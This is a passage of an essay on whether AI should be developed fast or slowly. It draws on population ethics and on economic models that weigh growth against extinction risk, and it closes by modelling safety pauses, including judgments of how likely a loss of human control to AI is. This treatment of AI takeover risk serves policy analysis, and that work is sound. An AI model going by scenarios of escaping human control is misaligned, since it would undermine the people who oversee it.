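Parfit considers a drunk driver whose victim loses a leg and so avoids conscription into a war that would have killed him. The driver is still to blame, because he could not have known that the injury would save the victim's life. But people who understand the non-identity problem know that their risky policy will not be worse for those it endangers. They look more like a surgeon who scars an unconscious patient's face to save his sight, and whom nobody would blame. The comparison holds only if existence compensates for danger as sight compensates for a scar. Parfit thinks it is a difficult question whether causing people to exist benefits them at all. If it does not, the later generation has been put at risk without compensation.

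He also compares two fourteen-year-old girls who each have a child and give it a poor start in life. The first could have waited and had a different child later, with better prospects, while the second was about to become sterile. Only the first girl seems open to criticism, even though the two children's lives are alike. Much of the objection therefore seems to depend on the alternative she passed up, which a complaint on her child's behalf does not capture.

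A complaint about imposed risk is strongest when the danger can't be undone. If the third generation could switch off the dangerous systems but chose to keep them for the benefits, its members would have to direct much of their complaint at one another. Judging development by the complaints people could make also leaves out people who are never born, since they can't complain.

### Choosing a rule for every generation

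Rawls used the veil of ignorance to ask how much each generation should save for the next. The people behind his veil all belong to one generation but don't know which. If they care only about themselves, they have no reason to save, because earlier generations either saved or did not, and their agreement can't change that. Following a suggestion by Jane English, Rawls later required them to choose a principle that they would also want all earlier generations to have followed.

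The same test could apply to risk. People who might be in the third generation of the growing-risk model would not want earlier generations to have passed on a 60% hazard, so they would have reason to limit how much risk any generation may pass on.

*Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* (Gustafsson and Mogensen, 2025) shows how the test fails when the choice also determines who exists. Suppose the first generation can either save, so that a second generation lives much better than the first, or save nothing and have no descendants. No one can coherently choose never to have existed. The people behind the veil can therefore work out that they belong to the first generation, because it is the only one whose existence doesn't depend on their choice. Being self-interested, they will save nothing and have no descendants. Rawls's requirement doesn't stop them, since there were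 no earlier generations. By the same reasoning, they could approve a fast path that was certain to make them the last generation.

Gustafsson and Mogensen's solution is for the choosers to treat their agreement as evidence of which principle all generations follow, not as the cause of their following it. Someone who might belong to a later generation would be glad to learn that every generation saves. The choosers can then no longer infer that they came first, and they can represent everyone who ever actually lives.

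Gustafsson and Mogensen argue that these people would maximise expected average welfare. They reject the measure Thomas prefers, expected total welfare divided by expected population, because it can recommend a plan that is worse for everyone. In one of their cases, one plan gives a single generation welfare of 2 or 18 on the toss of a coin, and another gives it 1 or 17. The first plan is clearly better. But if the result is 2, followers of Thomas's measure could add a second generation at welfare 4, and they would do so because it raises the average to 3. Because they foresee this, they score the first plan at 8 and the second at 9, and choose the second. Expected average welfare is 10.5 under the first plan and 9 under the second.

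This matters for the launch model with ten generations, where launching now is better by Thomas's measure and waiting is better by the expected average. The new veil also covers past people, but if we count ten past generations, waiting is still better unless their average welfare was above about 3.7. But in the constant-risk model, the fast path is still better by the expected average unless past lives were poor. On this account, fairness between generations can still permit a short human history, because the veil covers only people who live.

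### Future suffering and future happiness

In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) looks for a way to protect future people without implying a duty to create them. He distinguishes requiring reasons, which can make an act obligatory, from permitting reasons, which can only make it permissible. On his view, suffering in a future life is a requiring reason against creating that life, even if the life is good overall, while happiness in it is only a permitting reason in favour.

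On Pummer's view, it is permissible to create Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, if the alternative is to create nobody. But it is wrong to create her if one could instead create Bobby, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, because Amy's life contains no extra happiness to justify its extra suffering. Pummer leaves open whether Amy herself is wronged.

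On this view, pain and fear among later generations count against the fast path, even though those people owe their existence to it. But those who escape catastrophe on the fast path are happier than people on the slow path, which helps make choosing it permissible. Pummer doesn't settle how much happier they would have to be.

A sudden, painless catastrophe is harder to condemn, because it removes happiness without adding suffering. Here Pummer adds that a person's suffering gives a reason against creating her, which her happiness can partly cancel, or "silence". For example, a vaccine programme might lead to the creation of people who die at 60 instead of different people who die at 40, with equal suffering in each life. The longer lives contain more happiness, which silences more of the reason against creating them, so the programme is required. The same reasoning counts against a path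 of AI development on which later people die young.

Silencing also matters when comparing histories of different lengths. Every realistic life contains some suffering, so there are many more requiring reasons against a path with ten times as many generations. Pummer needs happiness to silence or outweigh them, and he leaves open how to add up these reasons across people.

He accepts that the happiness of possible people creates no duty to avoid extinction, though it can still permit sacrifices. He finds it plausible that one may choose an act very likely to create 10²⁰ happy people even if it means failing to save 100 existing lives. On this view, people alive now may accept slower benefits so that later generations can exist, but they do nothing wrong if they refuse.

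Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, calls person-affecting views like Pummer's "soft" and stricter ones "hard". In his example, people alive now could prevent extinction in a century and bring about 10¹⁷ wonderful future lives, but only by making their own lives barely worth living. Soft views at most permit this sacrifice, while hard views forbid it even if success is certain. Hard views would therefore also forbid choosing slow development for the sake of future births if it made people alive now worse off.

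| Reply to the non-identity problem | Later people die or live in danger | Later people are never born |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's comparison of different people | Counts against the fast path | Gives no guidance |
| Complaints about imposed risk | Those people can object | Nobody can object |
| Veil of ignorance, with an expected average | Matters by lowering the average | Has no weight in itself |
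| Pummer's view | Can make the fast path wrong | Permits sacrifices to prevent it, but never requires them |

### Whether neutrality about births can last

In his paper on the non-identity dilemma, Thornley argues that nobody can consistently treat creating happy people as optional. Suppose someone must create either Amy, with welfare 1, or Bobby, with welfare 100. Narrow person-affecting views permit either choice, while wide ones require creating Bobby.

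Against narrow views, Thornley adds the option of creating both Amy and Bobby at welfare 10, and each possible verdict is awkward:

- If creating Amy alone is still permissible, one may leave her at 1 when she could have had 10 and Bobby could have had a good life too.
- If creating both is permissible, one may cut Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 in order to add a mediocre life.
- If only creating Bobby alone is permissible, the new option has made it wrong to create Amy alone, although choosing the new option would itself be wrong.

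Thornley compares the last verdict to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie rather than blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard there was also cherry.

Pummer's rules seem to imply that verdict if no life contains suffering. He holds that if the same person could have had more happiness, there is a requiring reason to give it to her. This rules out creating Amy at 1 once she could have had 10, and it probably rules out creating Bobby at 10 when he could have had 100. A defender can say that the new option gives Amy a complaint she didn't have before. Thornley answers that her complaint then makes it wrong to create her at all, although her life would be good and the remaining option does nothing for her.

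Against wide views, he imagines two levers. Pulling the first creates Amy at welfare level 1, and pulling the second, later, prevents the creation of Bobby at welfare level 100. If each choice about creating a happy person is optional, it seems permissible to pull one lever and then the other. But if someone ties the levers together, so that they can only be pulled together or not at all, pulling both is wrong on a wide view. Defenders of wide views must say either that tying the levers together makes a moral difference or that having created Amy, perhaps decades ago, creates a duty to create Bobby now.

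They could accept that duty, since people often think earlier decisions bind later ones. Thornley replies that Amy already exists and the earlier decision makes no difference to Bobby, so it is unclear for whose sake the duty exists. This is a strong objection to views that base every duty on the interests of particular people.

If Thornley is right, we have a duty to create people with good lives when all else is equal, and preventing later generations from existing can be wrong even though nobody is left to complain. But slow development delays benefits to people alive today, so all else is not equal, and his argument does not settle how much they should give up so that others can be born.

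## Growth models that discount the future

Economists often study how much to give up for later people by imagining a planner who decides for everyone. The planner weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction by adding up welfare over time, much as the total view does. But extra consumption counts for less as people grow richer, and in most of these models welfare counts for less the later it occurs.

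### How long to run a risky AI

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, presents a model in which the planner chooses how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. (The journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, appeared in 2024.) Each year of use raises consumption by a fraction g and carries a hazard h. To keep things simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount every year for ever. Let c be consumption per person as a multiple of today's, and let u(c) be utility, the welfare that a year at that level brings. Expected welfare is then proportional to

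e^(−hT) × u(e^(gT)).

The population size and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best T. The optimal level of risk in this first model therefore does not depend on how heavily the future is discounted.

The planner also needs a price for life. Americans' choices about safety imply a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. Call this number v. Another year of AI adds g to consumption and costs h × v in expected loss of life, so it is worthwhile while

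h × v < g.

With growth of 10% and a hazard of 1% a year, the first year's risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, while growth adds 10%. But v, the value of life relative to consumption, rises as people grow richer, because they have better lives to lose and less use for extra money. The planner stops AI development when v reaches the ratio of growth to hazard, g/h, which is 10 here.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and v after T years is 6 + gT. Setting this equal to g/h gives

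T = 1/h − 6/g = 1/0.01 − 6/0.10 = 40 years.

Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

Economists measure how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer by a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If the coefficient is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much welfare as the one before. Utility is then 7 − 1/c, and v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are 57% richer than today. Reaching that level takes about 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. Jones's table agrees with the calculations for coefficients of 1 and 2, and for a coefficient of 3 it lists 2.4 years and a 2% chance of extinction.

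The 40-year answer is also very sensitive to the hazard. The formula gives less than seven years if the hazard is 1.5% a year, and above 1.67% the planner never switches the AI on. Jones describes his two values for the hazard, 1% and 2%, as completely made up.

Poorer people would accept more risk than richer people. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 times their yearly consumption. For that person, even a 2% hazard is equivalent to losing only 5% of consumption, so they would accept it in return for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 times their yearly consumption and would refuse even the 1% hazard. Most people in the world consume far less than the average American, so a planner who used their valuations would run the AI for longer.

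### Unlimited wealth and longer lives

In Jones's second model, a planner chooses once between adopting the AI permanently and never adopting it. Adoption carries a one-off risk of killing everyone. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. This model does discount later welfare. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept.

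| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With risk aversion of 2, even unlimited consumption adds little, because utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. If consumption would otherwise stay constant, raising utility to 7 would justify an extinction risk of up to 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Ordinary growth would raise utility towards 7 anyway, which halves the maximum acceptable risk to 7.1%. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and prefers the higher coefficients of risk aversion.

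But the ceiling may not be fixed. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, relays economist Philip Trammell's point that unlimited wealth buys a better life now than it would have a thousand years ago, because it can now buy medicines and other goods that didn't exist then. If AI keeps inventing things worth having, the ceiling rises and growth is worth more than the table indicates.

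The ceiling does not limit the value of longer lives, because a second century of life at a given level of welfare is worth as much to the planner as the first, apart from discounting. In the model, the discount rate, birth rate and death rate together make each year count 2% less than the one before, and halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5%. That change alone justifies a risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%, which is why the limits in the last two columns are so high.

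Giving the future more weight can lead the planner to accept more risk if AI lowers death rates. When Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, with risk aversion of 2 and unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves them. Births continue at the same rate in the model, so fewer deaths mean a permanently larger population.

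But the planner must choose between this AI and no AI, whereas the slow path is supposed to bring the same medicine later. Suppose a perfectly safe version would arrive in 25 years. By Jones's formulas, the 30% limit would then fall to about 13%, and the 91% limit to about 12%. Most of the planner's apparent willingness to gamble comes from the assumption that declining now rules out another chance later. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best if the risk can be lowered.

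### Growth without AI, and time to prepare

Houlden adds both missing options to the first model. Consumption now grows by 2% a year when the AI is off, instead of staying constant, and the danger is spread over the years of use. With nearly logarithmic utility, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. At another setting, the planner no longer uses the AI at all. The change is smaller at other settings because, Houlden explains, 2% growth afterwards adds little when AI has brought very fast growth.

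He then considers a six-month pause before an AI that brings growth of 30% a year at a hazard of 1%. He supposes that safety work during the pause cuts the hazard to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improves welfare only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9%. In the best case the pause raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%, while in other cases it lowers that value by around 0.4%.

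When Houlden let the planner choose the length of the pause, the best choice seemed to be no pause under most settings, though under a few it was 5 or even 13 years. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had stopped at solutions that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is also worthwhile under some other settings, so the original results are poor evidence that pausing is rarely worthwhile.

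### The price of a year of life

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much more cautious conclusions. ("P(doom)" is common shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) Their planner compares ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with an AI takeover that might bring growth of 30%. In their preferred case, with risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction is certain to follow eventually, the planner accepts the AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. If the hazard keeps rising with consumption, somewhat as in the growing-risk model, the planner rejects the AI unless the link between hazard and consumption is extremely weak.

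These limits depend heavily on how the model values life. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero when consumption is at a subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With risk aversion of 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. The last column below keeps Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but uses Jones's figure of six years of consumption.

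| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | The same with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

At Growiec and Prettner's preferred risk aversion, the choice of scale changes the limit by a factor of more than 50, so the 0.28% limit does not follow from ordinary risk aversion alone. The higher limits may still be wrong, because Jones's figure comes from decisions about small risks to individuals, and people may reasonably be more careful about the survival of humanity. Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows how closely attitudes to these two kinds of risk are related.

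They also calculate that, with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up as much as 87.5% of consumption every year for ever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Such a large sacrifice is plausible because, at 30% growth, people would be back at their starting level of consumption in about seven years.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks a similar question about spending over the next decade or so, and gives future generations no weight. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per person. How much to spend then depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

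In the main example, AI brings a one-off extinction risk of 1% in ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with the initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and wide ranges for the other inputs. In 65% of them, the best policy is to spend at least 1% of GDP a year, and the average is 8.1%. In 33%, the best policy is to spend nothing, because the risk is small and money does little to reduce it.

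Nobody has measured how effective such spending would be, so these percentages reflect Jones's assumptions and are not the odds that the spending is justified. Still, someone who cares only about people alive now can have good reason to spend heavily on safety. Counting as many future people as are alive today raises the share of simulations with spending of at least 1% from 65% to 84%. However, Jones assumes that AI development continues, so his paper does not show that slowing it down would be a good way to improve safety.

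### Impatience and the risk of extinction

One reason to give future benefits less weight is that nobody may be alive to enjoy them. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) examine how this risk affects an individual, a dynasty and a planner who have no other reason for impatience.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity faces a 1% chance of extinction each year, that 2.5% of people die each year of other causes, and that births make the population grow by 0.5% a year. A selfish individual could die either way before receiving a future benefit, and so discounts it by about 3.5% a year. A dynasty replaces members who die, so only extinction can end it. If it cares about the total welfare of its members, population growth offsets part of the extinction risk, and it discounts by about 0.5% a year. A planner for all of humanity discounts at the same rate in the long run.

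If the dynasty instead cares about average welfare, its growing numbers make no difference and it discounts by 1%. It averages welfare over the people alive in each period and then adds up the periods, so a longer history still counts for more. This differs from the average view, which divides total welfare by the number of people who ever live.

The paradox is that people who come to believe extinction is more likely have less reason to invest in the future. If the extinction hazard in the example were 2%, the dynasty that cares about total welfare would discount by about 1.5% a year. A benefit 50 years away would keep 47% of its value, down from 78%. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this helps explain why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes. They allow for an exception when people believe that a measure will lower the hazard itself, as a slow path is meant to do.

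### Discounting in the constant-risk model

The constant-risk model already allows for the chance that later generations never exist. It also measures welfare directly, so it needs no further discount to reflect that later people may be richer. Government discount rates, which Houlden puts at 2% in the United States and 3.5% in Britain, apply to money and can reflect this expected rise in wealth. With risk aversion of 1.5 and growth of 2%, rising wealth alone reduces the value of extra consumption by about 3% a year.

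What remains is pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight simply because it comes later. Let each generation count for a fraction b of the one before. The expected total for a path with welfare w and hazard h becomes

w / (1 − b(1 − h)).

The fast path has the larger total when 2/(1 − 0.8b) > 1/(1 − 0.98b), which means b < 1/1.16, or about 0.86. With 25-year generations, this threshold corresponds to a pure time preference of about 0.6% a year.

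| Pure time preference per year | Weight of each generation relative to the one before | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 9.1 | 22.6 |
| 0.5% | 0.88 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 1% | 0.78 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| 3% | 0.48 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

Discounting makes the size of the two hazards matter, where previously only their ratio did. If both were ten times lower, at 2% and 0.2% per generation, a time preference of just 0.06% a year would favour the fast path, because most of the lives at stake would be further away. So someone who discounts the future and thinks the original hazard estimates are far too pessimistic has a reason to prefer speed.

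In the launch model, the discount rate must be higher to favor the fast path, about 1.4% a year, because the slow path overtakes it sooner. In the constant-risk model, a planner with no time preference could also reach the 0.86 threshold if other dangers gave humanity a 14% chance of ending in each generation on both paths.

The main argument for pure time preference is that morality would otherwise demand too much of people alive now. So many people may live later that a small benefit to each could outweigh severe hardship today. Most people also care more about their children than about strangers centuries away, and a democratic government arguably should respect that. People in experiments are far more impatient than the models require. Growiec and Prettner cite a review in which the average individual discount rate is about 33% a year, though at that rate the next generation would count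 for less than a thousandth as much as this one.

The main argument against discounting future welfare is that a person's date of birth has no bearing on how much their life matters. At a discount rate of 0.6% a year, someone born 500 years from now counts for about a twentieth as much as someone born today, even if their lives are equally long and happy. The model accounts separately for differences in wealth and for the chance that future people will not exist, so neither explains the gap.

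This objection is hard to answer if the aim is to judge the two paths by the welfare of everyone who may ever live. Worry about excessive sacrifice is a reason to limit what any generation must give up, and special concern for the living is a reason to give them extra weight. Neither explains why someone born in 500 years should count more than someone born in 600, since both are strangers to everyone alive now. If the present generation gets extra weight and all later ones count equally, the fast path is better in the constant-risk model only when each living person counts more than 41 times as much as each person born later.

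## Whether slowing down lowers the total risk

The small models assume that the slow path is safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) disputes this, arguing that once risky technologies exist, stagnation is dangerous too, and that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Up to that rate, faster growth makes people richer and improves humanity's chance of survival.

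### Time spent in danger

Suppose the hazard depends only on the level of technology the world has reached, so that all the danger is state risk. Add up the hazards of all the years and call the sum the total hazard, H. The chance of survival is then e^(−H). If technology rises at speed g, a step of a given size takes (size of step)/g years, and each of those years carries the hazard h of that level. The total is

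H = sum over all levels of h × (size of step) / g.

Doubling the speed therefore halves the total hazard of crossing any given stretch of technology. In an invented example, a world that takes a century to cross it, at a hazard of 0.2% a year, faces a total hazard of 0.2 and has an 82% chance of survival. A world that crosses it twice as fast, at the same annual hazard, takes fifty years, so its total hazard is 0.1 and its chance of survival is 90%.

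The faster world is more likely to survive the century only if the higher levels of technology it reaches are safer. If its next fifty years are just as dangerous, its chance of surviving the century is also 82%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version of the paper distinguishes two cases. If the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough as technology advances, total hazard is finite and acceleration lowers it. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain eventually, so a temporary acceleration can't make it more likely.

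Permanent stagnation belongs to the second case, because even a small yearly hazard adds up without limit. At 0.2% a year, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 14%. In the 2024 paper's example, a disaster returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the century's other dangers again.

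The slow path does so well in the constant-risk model because the model has no safe level of technology to reach. Suppose instead that each path eventually leads to lasting safety, and that the fast path gets there after one generation at a 20% hazard. The slow path, with a 2% hazard per generation, would then be safer only if it got there within about eleven generations, or 275 years, because eleven generations at 2% carry about the same total risk as one at 20%.

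Moving faster also changes who bears the risk. Suppose the century in the example consists of fifty years at a hazard of 0.1% a year and fifty at 0.3%, followed by safety. The total is still 0.2. A world moving twice as fast reaches the more dangerous level after 25 years and safety after 50. By year 50, the chance of catastrophe is about 10% in the fast world and 5% in the slow one. By year 100, it is still 10% in the fast world but 18% in the slow one. The fast path is therefore more dangerous for people alive at the start, but it makes later generations more likely to exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in their January 2025 slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

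### Whether richer societies buy safety

The second mechanism explains why advanced technology might become safer. In the 2024 model, a planner can give up consumption to reduce danger, for example by banning a risky product or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rises with the level of technology and falls as people give up more. In the paper's main simulation, doubling technology doubles the hazard if people keep consuming the same share of what they could consume. Halving that share at a given level of technology cuts the hazard to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and spent the entire gain on safety would therefore halve its hazard without consuming any less than before.

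At first the planner accepts new dangers as they arrive. As people grow richer, they value safety more relative to consumption, as in Jones's models, and the planner gives up more consumption for it. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve and also look for in pollution. Expecting faster growth also justifies more protection now, because it makes the future more valuable.

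In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today, rises for roughly another 25 years and then declines. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

By the model's formulas, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, which halves it about every 170 years. Meanwhile, the share of potential consumption that people keep shrinks by 1.2% a year, so after a century at that rate it would be about 30% of its starting value. People would still grow richer in absolute terms. The result also requires a coefficient of risk aversion above 1. At lower values, the planner values extra consumption too much to ever make the world safe enough, and eventual catastrophe is certain.

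Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that growth lowers the risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner, so the result is not an argument against regulating dangerous technology. This part of the model doesn't support combining fast development with few rules.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that the data are consistent with models in which richer societies care more about safety. But it draws a different lesson from these models, which is that if safety deserves more weight as societies grow richer, there is reason to take it more seriously than speeding up growth.

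According to a forum *Summary* of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, he objected that the 2020 version of the model tied the danger to consumption, although the worst dangers plausibly come from new technology. The 2024 paper ties the danger directly to technology and treats this as an answer to him. It does answer his objection about where the danger comes from, but whether governments behave like the planner is a separate question.

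There are reasons to doubt that they do. A commenter in the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that fear of being conquered can drive a society to spend on dangerous technology, however rich it becomes. The 2024 paper cites Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of world output. That figure leaves out much relevant spending and the cost of safety rules, but Jones's models often justify spending at least 1% of GDP on AI risk alone.

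If safety policy doesn't keep up, speed can be harmful even when all the danger is state risk. In the earlier example of a century with hazards of 0.1% and 0.3%, this happens if the safeguards that end the danger depend on institutions that will be ready in year 100, whatever the pace of technology. The slow world still has an 82% chance of survival. The fast world reaches the more dangerous level after 25 years and stays there for 75, which lowers its chance to 78%. In a more extreme example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safeguards improve on a fixed schedule, and accelerating technology turns a finite total hazard into an infinite one, so the chance of survival drops to zero.

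### Danger from speed itself

Slowing down does not necessarily change the total risk of the transition to transformative AI, and in Jones's model of AI risk it has no effect on that total. Only stopping permanently avoids the remaining danger.

Faster development increases the total hazard if the yearly hazard rises more than proportionally with speed. Developers in a hurry might, for example, run several risky experiments at once instead of learning from each before starting the next. Doubling the speed would halve the dangerous period, so if it also quadrupled the yearly hazard, the total hazard would double.

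When both kinds of risk are present, the safest speed lies between the extremes. Take another invented example, in which g is speed and today's speed is 1. The state risk of the journey adds 0.2/g to the total hazard and the transition risk adds 0.05g²:

H = 0.2/g + 0.05g².

| Speed | Hazard from time spent | Hazard from transitions | Total hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.013 | 0.413 | 66% |
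| 1 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 78% |
| 1.26 | 0.159 | 0.079 | 0.238 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 43% |

Total risk is lowest when a slight increase in speed would add as much transition risk as the state risk it removes. This happens when 0.2/g² = 0.1g, so g³ = 2 and g is about 1.26. A modest acceleration would be slightly safer than today's speed, but a fourfold acceleration would be far more dangerous.

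With a transition term ten times larger, 0.5g², the safest speed would be about 0.58. Slowing down to that speed would raise the chance of survival from 50% to 60%. Whether the formula supports acceleration or restraint therefore depends on two quantities that nobody has measured for AI.

The December 2025 version of the paper says that if transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed, the safest growth rate can be finite, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This rules out permanent stagnation as the safest course, but leaves open whether AI is now developing too quickly and whether a pause of a year or two would help. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes this passage but took the paper to show something broader, that civilisation must outrun its risks and that pausing only lengthens exposure.

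A planner who tightens safety rules as development speeds up can make acceleration safer, even when transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model exaggerates this effect, because it assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. That is true of testing wastewater for new diseases, which covers every laboratory in a city, but not of protective equipment, which each laboratory has to buy for itself. AI safety testing seems closer to protective equipment, since every new model needs its own tests.

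The 2024 paper is also about technology as a whole. It acknowledges that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more for safety than speeding up or slowing down all research. Slowing AI is a similarly selective measure. It would let vaccine research continue, but it would delay any protection AI could provide.

Even in the 2024 simulation, a year in which all technology stood still would lower humanity's chance of survival by less than 0.1 percentage points. A one-year pause in AI would therefore reduce the total risk if it lowered the risk of the transition by a tenth of a point. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would reduce existential risk by about one percentage point, while adding 0.0001 points of natural risk. It also judges the state risks of nuclear war, climate change and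 natural pandemics too small to justify hurrying AI. The case for delay would hold even if the estimates of risk from asteroids or climate were far off, but it depends on whether people would use the year to make AI safer.

### What a year of delay could buy

Gan models that use of time directly. A laboratory divides its compute (chips and the power to run them) among serving customers, research on stronger AI and safety research. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Three quarters of that risk falls in the last three months, when the AI is strongest and improving fastest.

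These figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates. Other judgments are much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%.

Safety research in Gan's model builds up knowledge that protects against the current AI and every later one. Gan infers how productive this research is from another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that a system of safety assessments would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. He treats this reduction as the result of a 12-month pause at the start. To produce it, each month of research at the usual level has to cut all later hazard by 8.3%. Twelve such months cut the later hazard by nearly two thirds, and the first AI is so mild that waiting adds almost no danger.

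Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly hazard below about 5% across three companies and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. One policy that can meet both limits is to learn first: the laboratory spends a year using all its compute for safety research, then does the development it would have done at full speed. Because compute quadruples during that year, the same development needs an eighth of the laboratory's compute instead of half. The rest can go to safety, but customers get nothing until month 30.

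| Policy | Productivity of safety research, relative to the fitted value | Risk of catastrophe | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | none |
| A year of learning, then all spare compute on safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| The same | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| A year of learning, then the usual share on safety | 1 | 9% | 4.7% |
| The cheapest plan that keeps both promises, with 7.5 months of learning | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

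The second row shows the lowest productivity at which that plan fulfills both promises. If the risk at full speed were 10% instead of 75%, and every hazard were scaled down by the same factor, the plan's risk would be about 0.6%. The delay would then lower the risk by about 9 percentage points, compared with 67 in Gan's scenario.

If productivity is below 0.57, no plan can both stay within the limit on danger and meet the planned dates. Without safety knowledge, the final AI would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve its hazard almost six times. If the regulator kept the limit and allowed the dates to move, Gan's version of that rule would require a delay of 25 months at half the fitted productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

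If safety research achieved nothing, many kinds of slowdown would raise the total risk. A rule that limited research on stronger models to 7.7% of compute would raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer. Requiring the laboratory to do its research with models that are 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points.

A 12-month pause at the beginning would lower the risk by about 4.7 points even if safety research achieved nothing, because compute would keep growing during the pause and the laboratory would later pass through the dangerous levels more quickly. This result assumes that transition risk rises only in proportion to speed. If it rose more than proportionally, the burst of development after the pause could cancel the benefit, a problem researchers call a compute overhang.

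The best time to pause also depends on safety research. In Gan's main scenario, earlier is better, and at the usual level of safety research a month's pause starts to add risk after month 15.9. By then the AI is so dangerous to keep running that another month of learning adds more risk than it removes. But if the productivity of safety research tripled as models improved, and half of the early knowledge stopped being useful, the best time to start a year's pause would be after about nine months. That result is closer to Bostrom's advice to pause late, which relied on a similar rise in productivity.

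### What nobody has measured

Gan says that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. The figure of 8.3% a month is a judgment about overall risk converted into a rate. The model therefore shows how productive the research would have to be for a year of delay to work, but it isn't independent evidence that the delay would work.

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes between restraining AI capabilities, making safety progress, and evaluating risk. Restraint gives developers time, but they need to use it to make safety progress, and they need reliable evaluation to know when they have done enough. Without it, they could end a pause too early or prolong one that had stopped helping.

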